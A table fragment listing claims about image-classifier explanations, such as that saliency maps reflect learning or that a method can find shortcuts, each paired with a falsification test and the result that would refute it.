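| The scores predict the size of each effect | Compare predicted and measured changes for a stated kind of intervention | The errors exceed the tolerance set in advance |
| The pixels work through the original channels | Repeat the insertion test without the channels that supported the clean prediction | Much more of the score survives than with ordinary heatmaps |
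| This pathway carried the prediction | Keep only the pathway, then remove it, with originally silent neurons held at zero | The prediction disappears when only the pathway is kept, or survives its removal |
| The map reflects learning | Randomise all the weights, on a task where a random network should use different pixels | The logits change but the map stays far more similar than chance |
| The classifier relies on this watermark | Add and remove it, and change a patch of the same size elsewhere | The output changes no more than with the other patch |
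| This method can find shortcuts | Apply it to networks that do and do not use a planted mark | It highlights the mark about as often in both |
| A constraint makes explanations more faithful | Compare it with no constraint and with a random constraint of equal strength, using a test that it does not optimise | It does no better than either control |
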